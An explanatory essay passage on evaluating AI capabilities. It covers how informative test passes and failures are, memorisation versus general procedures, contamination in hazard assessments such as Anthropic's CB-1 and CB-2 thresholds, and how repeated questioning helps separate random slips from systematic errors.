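A pass and a failure on the same test may not be equally informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to rely on memorised answers or on a general procedure. Suppose also that a model relying on memory fails a changed-rule test 95% of the time, while one with a general procedure fails it 50% of the time because the new rule is awkward to apply.

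If the model fails, the probability that it relies on memory rises from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. The failure is weak evidence because a model with a general procedure would also fail half the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has a general procedure rises from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or 91%. The real percentages are usually unknown, but an evaluator can still ask how often a system with the right procedure would fail.

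Conclusions about other tasks need a further assumption. Millière and Buckner discuss tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a 2023 study, GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of recognising when someone holds a false belief. Another researcher then made small changes to the questions, and performance fell sharply.

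A child's success on a few such questions supports predictions about everyday life because psychologists have independent evidence about how children acquire and use the ability. A language model may reach the same answers in a different way. As Millière and Buckner point out, even success on the altered questions would not automatically justify the same conclusion about a model. The evaluator would also have to test the model on the other tasks, or find evidence that it uses the same mechanism for them.

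### Recall can be enough

A memorised ability still counts. A model that has memorised the default passwords of common devices could help someone break into one, even if it couldn't discover a new security flaw. It could also help an owner who had lost the manual. Neither person needs a general method, because the right password is enough.

Anthropic's safety assessments use one threshold, CB-1, for the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities.

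Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. According to MCNAIR's independent review of the evidence, Anthropic concluded that Mythos would not let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised experts the team would need for a novel weapon.

Somebody has already worked out how to make a known weapon, so recalled knowledge could provide a substantial part of the help an AI system gives to someone trying to make one. An evaluator who discounted such knowledge as "only memorised" would understate the danger.

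However, the two thresholds do not correspond exactly to recall and reasoning. Someone using a known method may need help with unexpected problems, and an expert working on something new also draws on much memorised knowledge. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi objects that Anthropic narrowed the definition of the higher threshold from significant help with novel weapons to replacing scarce human expertise. A model could fall short of the narrower threshold and still give significant help in other ways.

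The purpose of an assessment therefore determines what to do about contamination. Suppose a model scores 90% on public questions about a hazardous subject and 60% on fresh ones. The 60% is the better predictor of its performance on new problems. But if the public questions cover information that someone could misuse directly, the 90% is more relevant, because the model can supply that information however it learned it.

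### A general procedure can still be unreliable

A system with stored answers can be more dependable than one with a general procedure. Suppose a company has a list of 500 common customer questions with checked answers. A lookup system answers every question on the list correctly and passes all others to staff. A general system answers everything and is right 95% of the time.

If 98% of customers' questions are on the list, the lookup system answers 98% of all questions correctly, compared with 95% for the general system. The general system gives more correct answers only if more than 5% of questions are not on the list. Even then, the company may prefer the lookup system, because it leaves a question unanswered where the general system might give a wrong answer. A language model with memorised answers lacks this advantage, since it may produce a plausible answer to a question it has never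 seen.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the right procedure is missing, as the overridden moves in Leela's network showed. Millière and Buckner accept that a model can perform worse than its underlying ability allows, but they warn that explaining a failure this way needs independent support. Otherwise someone could excuse any failure by claiming that the model had the ability.

An evaluator can get some of that support by repeating each question. Suppose a model makes random slips and has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. If it answers each question five times and the evaluator takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to about 94%. If the model instead scores 80% because it uses a heuristic that always fails on a fifth of the questions, repetition won't raise its accuracy.

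A persistent error doesn't prove that the procedure is missing, because a network that consistently overrides a correct solution would also give the same wrong answer every time. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs to look inside the network or change the conditions, for example by letting the model write out its steps.
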